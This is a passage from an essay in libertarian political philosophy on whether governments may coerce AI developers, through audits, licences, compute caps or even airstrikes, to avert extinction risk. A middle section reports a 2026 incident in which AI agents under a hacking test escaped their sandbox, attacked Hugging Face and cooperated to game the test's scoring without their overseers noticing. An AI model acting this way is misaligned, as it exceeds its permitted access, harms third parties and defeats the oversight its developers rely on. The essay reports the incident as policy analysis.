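Some of the people who build these systems give higher figures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that staff at both companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human values, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

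Others are more pessimistic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

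Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that has published 12 of the 22 it recorded. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. Safety staff may understand the danger better than others, or they may have chosen the job because they already feared it.

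The statements are better evidence about responsibility, which on Nozick's account affects how much defensive force is permitted. A company cannot easily claim to be blameless if its own researchers have said publicly that its work might kill everyone.

### Loss of control in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it. Insider.gr adds that the researchers running the test did not know about the attack at the time, and other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

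This incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for a while without noticing, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in an attack nobody asked for. That makes it hard to believe that developers can be relied on to contain whatever they build. But the incident does not show that an AI system could keep running once people were determined to shut it down, or that it could kill on a large scale.

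People who expect extinction will reply that the agents needed no malice to break into Hugging Face. They did it because it was useful for something else, and a much more capable system might kill people for the same reason. That is a fair reading of how the attack began, but it does not show how likely extinction is. The institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion, and only a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. Someone with those views could have expected an incident like the one in July, and has little reason to give up the 2 per cent estimate because of it.

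### Extinction by default

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a far higher probability in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises it, the argument has roughly these premises:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
2. Developers grow neural networks by training them instead of designing them part by part, so engineers cannot inspect a system's plans.
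3. The goals that developers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

The conclusion that everyone dies also requires the premise that such a system would be able to kill everyone and would have goals that give it a reason to. The events of 2026 support this premise least.

Modest disagreements about each premise produce very different conclusions. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Someone who gives each a 30 per cent chance gets 0.8 per cent. Both figures may be too low because they exclude other routes to extinction, such as people using AI to engineer a virus. But the calculation helps explain how intelligent people who have read the same arguments can give estimates that differ by a factor of fifty.

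### Sceptics and people who distrust the numbers

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 20 per cent. Some of the more optimistic members of the 2026 panel thought mass death would most plausibly involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Others expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

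The expectation that governments will restrict AI is a poor reason to oppose coercion. If a forecaster thinks the risk is low because governments will act in time, her estimate already includes the benefits of coercion, and the risk without it must be higher. The whole panel's estimates may assume some government restrictions, since its median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

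Another objection is that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", though he also said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. AI Impacts also warns readers to treat its figures with caution.

If nobody can estimate the risk, a government cannot show that taking chips from a bystander, such as a film studio, would prevent enough harm to justify it. But a developer who says the risk is unknowable is admitting that he cannot assure other people they are safe. Nozick's reasoning about enforcement procedures of unknown reliability would support a temporary halt to training that compensated those it disadvantaged and left the film studio alone.

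### How far coercion would lower the risk

The gap between the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress is the best rough guide. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the difference of 4 percentage points by 2050 means that moving from rapid to slow progress would avert at least 32 million expected deaths, even if there were no chance of extinction.

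A ban might achieve much less. The experts were imagining slow progress, perhaps because the technology proves difficult. Under a ban, people would still know how to build dangerous systems, and some developers might move abroad or work in secret. Someone who thinks extinction is certain once anyone builds a superhuman system also has to explain how a ban would last, or how people would use the extra time to make such systems safe.

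Voluntary measures might achieve part of the reduction without a ban. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Irving thought this was too little and said companies could stop on their own. In the study of 272 experts, "pragmatic mitigations" would have made AI harms less severe but still left at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from each of five kinds of risk, including dangerous capabilities and weapons. Companies might adopt some of those mitigations voluntarily, but coercion could still help reduce the remaining risk.

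Coercion could also lead to war between nuclear powers, or to a state that never gives up its emergency powers. These dangers may be why some people who think the risk is high don't support a slowdown. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 per cent said faster progress would.

### Deaths from delayed medical progress

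Delay would also cause deaths if advanced AI would have produced new treatments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel forecasts that if AI progresses rapidly, over a million fewer people will die from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and life expectancy will rise by ten years.

Suppose a ban lasted ten years and delayed treatments that would save a million lives a year. The delay would lead to 10 million deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 0.125-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. That increase is slightly larger than the sceptics' estimate of the total risk, so by their estimate the ban would do more harm than good even if it eliminated the risk.

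The rise in life expectancy matters more. About 60 million people die each year, so if the rise came ten years later, 600 million people would die before it arrived. If each lost ten years, they would lose 6 billion years of life in total. A typical person now alive has about 40 years left, so this equals 150 million deaths, or about 1.9 percentage points of extinction risk. The true loss would probably be smaller, because not all of those people would have gained a full ten years, and a ban on the most capable systems could still let researchers use narrower ones to design drugs.

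The same arithmetic also supports the case of those who expect extinction. If AI would otherwise soon kill everyone, a ten-year delay would give 8 billion people nearly 80 billion more years of life, equivalent to preventing about 2 billion deaths. Anyone who counts the medical benefits of rapid progress should also use the risk estimate for rapid progress, which is twice as high.

A libertarian might ask whether the government would be killing the patients or only failing to save them. The difference matters a great deal under a ratio threshold. If killing one person requires saving 1,000, a government that counts as killing 10 million patients would have to save 10 billion people, which is more than are alive. Nobody has a right to have others invent a cure, but patients do have a claim against people who stop them from buying one from a willing seller who was entitled to make it. If he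 could make it only by risking everyone's life, the ban takes nothing from the patients that he could rightfully have sold them. Their deaths still reduce the number of lives the ban saves, but they don't count as killings. Patients whose treatment depends on a harmless drug company would have a much stronger complaint if the ban closed that company too.

### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The tests for uncertain harm can use the sceptics' 0.12 per cent as a low estimate of the probability of extinction and Irving's 50 per cent as a high one. A middle estimate of 5 per cent is reasonable but may be too high, since the median expert gave that figure for a catastrophe that would leave most people alive. A ban that slowed progress as much as the panel's slow scenario might remove 80 per cent of the risk, and a leaky one might remove 10 per cent. Assuming a life is worth $10 million, the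 table shows how much property a government could take from unwilling people at two ratios of harm averted to harm done.

| Risk of extinction | Share removed by the ban | Expected deaths averted | Property limit at 20,000 to 1 | Property limit at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 per cent | 10 per cent | 960,000 | $480 million | $9.6 billion |
| 0.12 per cent | 80 per cent | 7.7 million | $3.8 billion | $77 billion |
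| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 million | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| 5 per cent | 80 per cent | 320 million | $160 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 400 million | $200 billion | $4 trillion |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 3.2 billion | $1.6 trillion | $32 trillion |

With a fixed threshold of 1 million deaths, the leaky ban narrowly fails on the low estimate of extinction risk, and every other case passes. So the probability of extinction makes little difference, provided a ban would work at all and would do little harm. If the delay causes 10 million deaths, both bans fail on the low estimate. If it does harm equivalent to 150 million deaths, the leaky ban also fails on the middle estimate, but the effective ban still passes.

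Under a ratio threshold, whose losses count can matter more to a strict libertarian than whether the risk is 5 or 50 per cent. Suppose a ban would cost people who endanger nobody $100 billion. At 20,000 to 1, the middle estimate would justify an effective ban but not a leaky one. Now suppose the developers would lose another $1.9 trillion. If imposing a serious risk crosses people's boundaries, stopping the developers is self-defence and their losses don't count against the ban. If it doesn't, as Rothbard and Warren would probably say, their losses count too, and at 20,000 to 1 even the high estimate wouldn't justify a ban costing $2 trillion.

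The table overstates the deaths of people now alive, because many of them will die of other causes before 2100, and the median expert places 3 of the 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk after 2050. The timing of the risk also affects when a government may act. If Williams is right that everyone may be dead within three years, a government that waits could lose its last good chance to prevent it. But if the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is only 0.3 per cent, as the panel estimates, a government should wait for better evidence, unless cheaper chips or wider knowledge of how to build dangerous systems would make a ban much harder to enforce later.

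## What coercion the exception would permit

Even if the risk of extinction from AI is grave and likely enough to justify some coercion, a government may coerce AI developers, and everyone else a ban would affect, only in ways that help prevent extinction. Similarly, a woman may smash a window to escape a fire, but she may not also take the television, because taking it does not help her escape.

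### Conditions on any exception

If only the prevention of a catastrophe can justify an infringement, the infringement has to meet six conditions:

- It must be likely to work, however terrible the danger.
- It must be necessary. If companies would take the same precaution voluntarily, forcing them prevents no further harm.
- It must infringe rights as little as possible. If sealing a set of chips would work as well as melting them down, melting them does extra damage for no benefit.
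- It must be proportionate, so that the harm it averts meets the threshold for the right in question.
- It must end when the danger does, because the right itself never lapsed.
- Someone other than the officials who want the measure must be able to review it.

These conditions also apply to each step from a mild measure to a harsher one. Suppose the mild measure does harm h₁ and averts harm H₁, while the harsh one does h₂ and averts H₂. With a required ratio of k, the government may choose the harsh measure only if

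H₂ − H₁ ≥ k × (h₂ − h₁).

Suppose inspections would cost unwilling people $1 billion and avert $40 trillion of expected harm, while confiscating their chips would cost them $50 billion and avert $50 trillion. Compared with doing nothing, confiscation just meets a threshold of 1,000 to 1. But compared with inspections, it costs another $49 billion and averts only another $10 trillion, a ratio of about 204 to 1, so the government should stop at inspections.

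### Disclosure and audits

The mildest measures require developers to tell others what they are doing. These infringe a developer's claims over its own papers and premises. If its work seriously endangers people, those people can demand this information in self-defence. A government that demands it from a harmless developer needs evidence that outsiders cannot otherwise tell which developers are harmless. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of this, since even the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know that their agents were attacking another company.

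American states have begun with measures of this kind. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States* that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further in July, becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

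The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is voluntary, so it doesn't infringe companies' rights and needs no exception. If companies made strict enough promises and kept them, the accord would also weaken the case for compulsion.

Audits could be justified even on the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12 per cent risk of extinction. If audits removed a hundredth of that risk, they would avert 96,000 expected deaths, or $960 billion of harm at $10 million a life. If the harm averted had to be at least 20,000 times the cost to unwilling companies, audits could cost them up to $48 million. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the limit would be $960 million. A fixed threshold of 1 million deaths would forbid the audits.

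It is less clear that audits would remove even a hundredth of the risk. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require large developers to be audited each year on whether they had followed their own safety plans, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Only the very largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines the very largest as companies with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years.

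The licensed organisation would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is reasonable for a utilitarian, but a follower of Nozick would deny that benefits to a company's customers make up for endangering people who never agreed to the risk.

### Strict liability

Strict liability may not infringe any right insofar as it only compensates victims, because a developer whose system has injured someone already owes that person something. It requires proof that the system caused the injury. Two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

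Hanson's multiplied damages and compulsory insurance go beyond compensation and infringe the developer's right to its money, so a government would need evidence that ordinary damages would leave developers too careless. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, gives a hypothetical example in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The company, which he values at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid in full, so it would have little financial reason to prevent the other $4.2 trillion of damage.

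### Licences

Normally a company may use its own property unless someone shows that it is endangering others, but under licensing it has to wait for permission. This infringes the property and contract rights of every applicant, safe or dangerous, and the contract rights of customers who want to buy from them. To justify licensing, a government would have to show that some AI systems could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop them afterwards, and that officials could recognise those systems in advance.

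The FRONTIER Act would require less than this. A large developer would have to register before working on its most powerful models, but registering would take only a disclosure statement and a fee. Senate negotiators want to go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further still. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan to require every AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. Companies would also have to give a union representative a seat on the board and stay out of retail and banking. It is hard to see how these rules would prevent extinction, though there may be other good arguments for them.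 Even if a catastrophe exception justified the safety tests in a charter, it would not justify everything else Congress attached to the charter.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's provisions on emergency orders are the closest thing to a written catastrophe exception. They would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, its release or its internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

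The bill covers most of the six conditions. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, describe any correction that would make the model safe enough, and lift the order once the danger had passed. He could restrict some uses of a model instead of stopping all work on it. At a hearing, he would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

Its provisions for review are weaker. The Secretary, or an officer he chose, would conduct the hearing on the Secretary's own order. A court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it only if the company raised a constitutional claim. It could overturn the final order only if that order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rival draft, circulated by Anthropic, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge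 to halt a model. This satisfies the review condition better, but a judge might act too slowly, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to halt.

The bill also sets a very low minimum for a catastrophe: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. At a ratio of 20,000 to 1, preventing $1 billion of harm would justify taking only $50,000 from people who threatened nobody. Suspending a leading model would cost far more. So for dangers near the minimum, a libertarian who wants a high threshold would have to justify the order as self-defence against the developer, an argument that would not allow him to restrict a bystander.

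### Limits on computing power

A cap on the computing power used in training is easier to enforce than a rule against dangerous models, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger. The cap infringes an owner's right to use his chips as he chooses. A high cap affects only a few developers. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cap at that level would affect almost no hospitals or film studios.

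To justify a cap, a government needs evidence that larger training runs are more dangerous and that developers cannot get the same results from smaller ones. As training methods improve, smaller runs may produce the same results. Officials would then have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would restrict more people who endanger nobody.

Stopping the construction of data centres is a cruder measure, because it restricts owners whether they plan to train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. That is a poor time limit, because if Congress never agreed on those laws, builders would have to wait forever, even after the danger had passed.

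### Chip tracking

Tracking infringes people's right to use their chips without reporting on themselves, and most of the people it affects are bystanders. The evidence must show that some developers would otherwise obtain chips secretly and that tracking would catch them. Smuggling cases are some evidence for the first claim. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a data centre company that its agents had investigated on suspicion of smuggling chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

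Tracking chips is not always coercive. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Buyers who accept this as a condition of sale have consented to it, but a government that imposed the same check on people who already owned their chips would infringe their rights. The argument from extinction could justify export controls meant to keep China behind only if those controls also made extinction less likely.

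### Confiscation

Confiscation infringes an entire property right, since the owner can no longer use, sell or keep the thing. Unless he was using his chips to endanger others, the government needs an exception to take them and may have to pay him for them. In either case, it needs evidence that no milder measure, such as disconnecting the chips and sealing the building, would work.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permit something close to confiscation. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, and a company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty". Destroying a system that could kill everyone is easy to defend, but the proposal also covers any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and such a system might not be dangerous. Dissolving the company, if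 that is what the death penalty means, would also hurt investors and staff who knew nothing about the offence. If destroying the system had already removed the danger, only deterrence or punishment could justify dissolving the company.

### Bans on research and publication

A ban on research infringes people's liberty to study what they like with their own equipment, and a ban on publication stops them from sharing their findings with willing readers. Unlike a developer, a researcher who publishes a theorem endangers no one unless somebody else uses it to build a dangerous system. Gewirth would say that the builder is then responsible for the harm, because the builder's action came between the publication and the harm. A ban would therefore usually need a catastrophe exception, as well as evidence that the particular result would help people build such a system and that they would not soon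 discover it themselves.

This evidence might exist for a detailed recipe. Such evidence is much harder to imagine for a whole field, because most of the work would be harmless and much of the dangerous knowledge would already be public. Sanders and Casar would stop people from developing and deploying superintelligent systems, but they list no penalty for writing about them. This seems the right place to draw the line, at least while building such a system takes a lot of computing power, which a government can restrict instead.

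### Imprisonment

Prison infringes the right to control one's own body, which libertarians value most after life itself. A government would use prison to enforce the other measures, so imprisoning someone requires evidence that the underlying order was justified, that this person knowingly defied it, and that fines would not have been enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, someone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. Sanders and Casar would allow up to twenty years, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

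The emergency orders would also bind people outside the company who knew of an order and helped the developer break it. This fits the argument from self-defence fairly well, since it would cover a power company that knowingly helped, but not one that had never heard of the order. A more troubling rule would prevent anyone from challenging the validity of a final order in enforcement proceedings. The developer could have challenged the order in court beforehand, but an engineer might not have had the money or the standing. If the order was unjustified, imprisoning her for disobeying it would violate her rights.

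### Huemer's case for surveillance

All these measures assume that officials know whom to restrict. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, worries about a future in which they do not. He is a libertarian, and presents the argument as one that he finds hard to answer:

1. Extinction would be extraordinarily bad. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it would cost about 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 100 million expected deaths.
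2. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and they can use almost any powerful technology for harm.
3. So one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. Among billions of people, someone will want to.
5. Governments cannot prevent this by controlling only the most dangerous technologies, because they may not foresee them all. Defences may fail for the same reason, and attack is usually cheaper than defence.
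6. The remaining solution seems to be to watch everyone all the time, government officials included.

The fourth premise could be true even if very few people were murderous. Suppose each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding to destroy the world in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹), or more than 99.9 per cent. Some readers suggested better moral education. Huemer replied that people are already taught not to murder, which makes murder rare, but not rare enough if a single murderer could kill everyone.

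Other readers pointed out that governments have killed more people than any private criminal. Huemer agrees that governments are dangerous, but thinks a large group is much less likely to choose extinction than the most destructive individual among billions. That answers the objection if a government only has to refrain from destroying the world, but it does not show that a government with total surveillance would use it only to prevent extinction. Another reader noted that even tyranny might not delay extinction for long, in which case it would fail the first condition on any exception.

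For AI, the fifth premise is currently the weakest. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and a government can watch their data centres without watching everybody's home. The premise would become stronger if people learned to train equally dangerous systems on ordinary computers. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar expects enforcement to spread from chip factories to anyone who uses a lot of electricity, and then to other technologies that officials consider dangerous. This isn't inevitable, but the risk is a good reason to require new evidence for every extension.

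### Whether a permanent emergency is an exception

Suppose a woman carries a plague with no known cure and has to live in isolation for the rest of her life. The isolation permanently infringes her right to liberty, but her case is still an exception because almost everyone else remains free. It also makes sense to say she keeps the right, since her jailers owe her comfort and company and must release her if somebody finds a cure.

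Under Huemer's surveillance, everyone would be in her position. People might still have a right to privacy in the sense that officials owed them an apology, but no one could rely on it. Surveillance would be the rule, and people would get their privacy back only if the danger ended. If the alternative really was extinction, a libertarian might be right to accept this, but she could no longer call it an exception to a society based on rights.

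Short time limits do not fully solve the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could keep a final order in force for ten years by renewing it about 40 times. Each renewal would need a new finding, but a suspended model gives officials little new evidence. If nothing terrible happens, the order may have worked or may never have been needed. One remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last. A government may not have time to find a milder measure in the first month, but by the tenth year it has a much weaker excuse and should have to show what it has tried.

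### Free-market writers who accept some rules

Ball calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, and opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. But in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he supports rules against catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He argues that these disasters would be terrible, that national defence is a main reason to have a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent them. He also argues that governments will interfere anyway, so people who distrust them should help decide how they do it. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* says some of his former allies called him a turncoat.

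His argument about incentives supports rules for developers who impose serious risks. The prediction that governments will interfere anyway gives libertarians a reason to help write the rules, but it does not show that the rules respect anyone's rights.

Ball wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies, and the licensed organisations in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar role. But if a catastrophe followed, the victims could sue such an organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Libertarians should dislike this limit, because people harmed by a careless assessment would lose a claim to compensation that they might otherwise have had.

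He also borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". Perpetual interference fails the time limit on a catastrophe exception, but it could still be legitimate as self-defence against a continuing risk, like a permanent rule against storing dynamite in a block of flats.

Ball opposes a pause mainly because he is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. He writes on Hyperdimensional that researchers have made more progress than many expected in making AI systems behave as intended. He also thinks knowledge is too scattered, and companies too protective of their data, for one system to know everything. Huemer is more hostile to government than Ball, but he takes extinction much more seriously and cannot find a good argument against constant surveillance. So two people who value liberty highly can disagree about a ban because they disagree about the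 risk rather than about rights.

### Private force against developers

Even if a government may close a laboratory to prevent extinction, a private citizen may not attack it. Nozick gives the state no permissions that individuals lack, but the citizen could not meet the conditions that the government has to meet.

Violence is not necessary while people can still campaign, sue, vote and persuade companies to stop, and the bills in Congress show that they still can. Violence is also very unlikely to work. Even if the attacked company never recovered, its competitors would carry on, and the public would have a new reason to distrust everyone who warns about AI. An attack could also kill cleaners, guards and engineers. Their deaths would be certain or nearly certain, while the attack would barely reduce the risk of extinction.

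The attacker would also be judging his own case, and no one could reverse his decision after someone had died. Huemer's observation about human variety applies to would-be rescuers too. If a million people were convinced that AI was about to kill everyone, and only one in 10,000 of them treated this as permission to use force, there would be 100 attacks, probably by the people with the worst judgement. Nozick let a protection agency stop people from enforcing their rights by unreliable methods, and a self-appointed enforcer who follows no procedure is the clearest example of someone it could stop. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want states to enforce a ban, have publicly rejected violence by individuals.

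A private person could still act in a true emergency. For example, a technician might see that a system in her charge is about to release a virus and cut its power. She has direct evidence, no time to call anyone and a harmless way to stop it, and her employer and the courts can review what she did afterwards. A man planning an attack has time to take his evidence to the authorities instead. If they don't believe him, he has reason to look for better evidence, but their disbelief doesn't justify using force.

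## The 2023 call for an enforced international shutdown

Yudkowsky rejects private attacks on AI companies, but he wants governments to be willing to bomb a data centre. He made this case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME magazine in March 2023, just after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He replied that six months was far too short. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought that learning to make a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

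He proposed:

- an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies;
- the closure of all large clusters of the chips that developers use for training;
- a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient;
- the tracking of every such chip sold;
- a willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if a country outside the agreement was building one.

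He might have exempted systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He also wrote that governments should rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. In his view, nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

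Some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered on Twitter that a country would become a target only if it built a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth. He said the allies should then destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened to use nuclear weapons. He was willing to risk retaliation, but he wanted to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted the allies to announce their policy well in advance, so that nobody would build such a data centre expecting them to back down.

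He also answered libertarians who accused him of calling for violence. He wrote that all law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he argued, may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought his critics were punishing him for admitting this and ignoring an important difference between lawful and unlawful force.

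Yudkowsky is right that a treaty backed by force is no more violent in principle than most laws. But a follower of Nozick cannot accept lawfulness as a justification. A legal procedure can make it more likely that somebody has checked the evidence, though the government still needs a reason that would justify anyone in dropping the bomb.

His frankness also makes the plan harder to defend. He said that threatening force is not very different morally from using it, even if the threat works and nobody dies. So he can't defend the airstrikes by saying they would probably never happen. The plan is easier to justify under the expected-harm test than under his own standard, because under that test a threat with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a strike counts for only a hundredth of the strike's harm.

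### From the article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky had the same political aim for his 2025 book with Soares. The Decoder's article *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn as they call for global AI shutdown* quotes him as saying he would call the book a success only if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down.

In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition and begin as the only members of its Executive Council. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval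 and monitoring. The ban would cover training models well behind the leaders of the time, such as the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

The other rules would affect many more people. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and film studios as well as AI companies. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Officials would interview people who used to do such research, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

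The draft's article on "Protective Actions" is a more cautious version of the airstrike proposal. Except in emergencies, a government would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or about to try, the government could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.

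These provisions meet several of the conditions on a catastrophe exception, but the review is weak. A single government could attack, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, each would help judge its own strikes.

### The argument as a catastrophe exception

Yudkowsky did not write for libertarians or present the shutdown as an exception to anyone's rights. Restated as a catastrophe exception, his argument would go roughly as follows.

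1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI system with anything like present methods, everyone will die.
2. Someone will build one unless governments stop large training runs everywhere.
3. Governments can stop them only if they are willing to use military force against a country that refuses.
4. Using that force would do far less harm than extinction.
5. It would also infringe the rights of people who threaten nobody.
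6. Governments may infringe such rights when nothing less would prevent a catastrophe and the harm averted is great enough compared with the harm done.
7. So governments may enforce the shutdown by military force, even if this harms people who threaten nobody.

Yudkowsky states the first two premises outright. He also says that the ban may have to be backed by force, though he claims only that the plan might work and does not expect any government to adopt it. He considers extinction worse than nuclear war, which implies that force would be the lesser harm. A libertarian has to add the two premises about rights. Yudkowsky admits that enforcement could kill people, but his only reason for accepting this is that he believes everyone will otherwise die. That reason may satisfy a consequentialist, but Rothbard would deny that it permits anyone to infringe rights.

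The draft treaty needs a weaker premise about the danger, so its case depends less on Yudkowsky's confidence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and point out that governments regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent far smaller risks. But with a 10 per cent risk, force has to pass the expected-harm test, because there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone would survive without it.

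### Workers and neighbours

Suppose a strike on a data centre would kill 20 engineers who are knowingly training a forbidden system, and 180 guards, cleaners and people living nearby. The defence argument allows a government to destroy the developer's machines. If Yudkowsky is right that the system would certainly kill everyone, the argument probably also justifies killing the engineers when nothing less would stop them, since Nozick permits deadly force against a deadly threat. If the risk of everyone dying were 1 per cent, killing the engineers would be much harder to justify.

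The defence argument does not permit killing the other 180 people. They are like the neighbour whose greenhouse stands between the householder and the arsonist, except that they would lose their lives rather than property.

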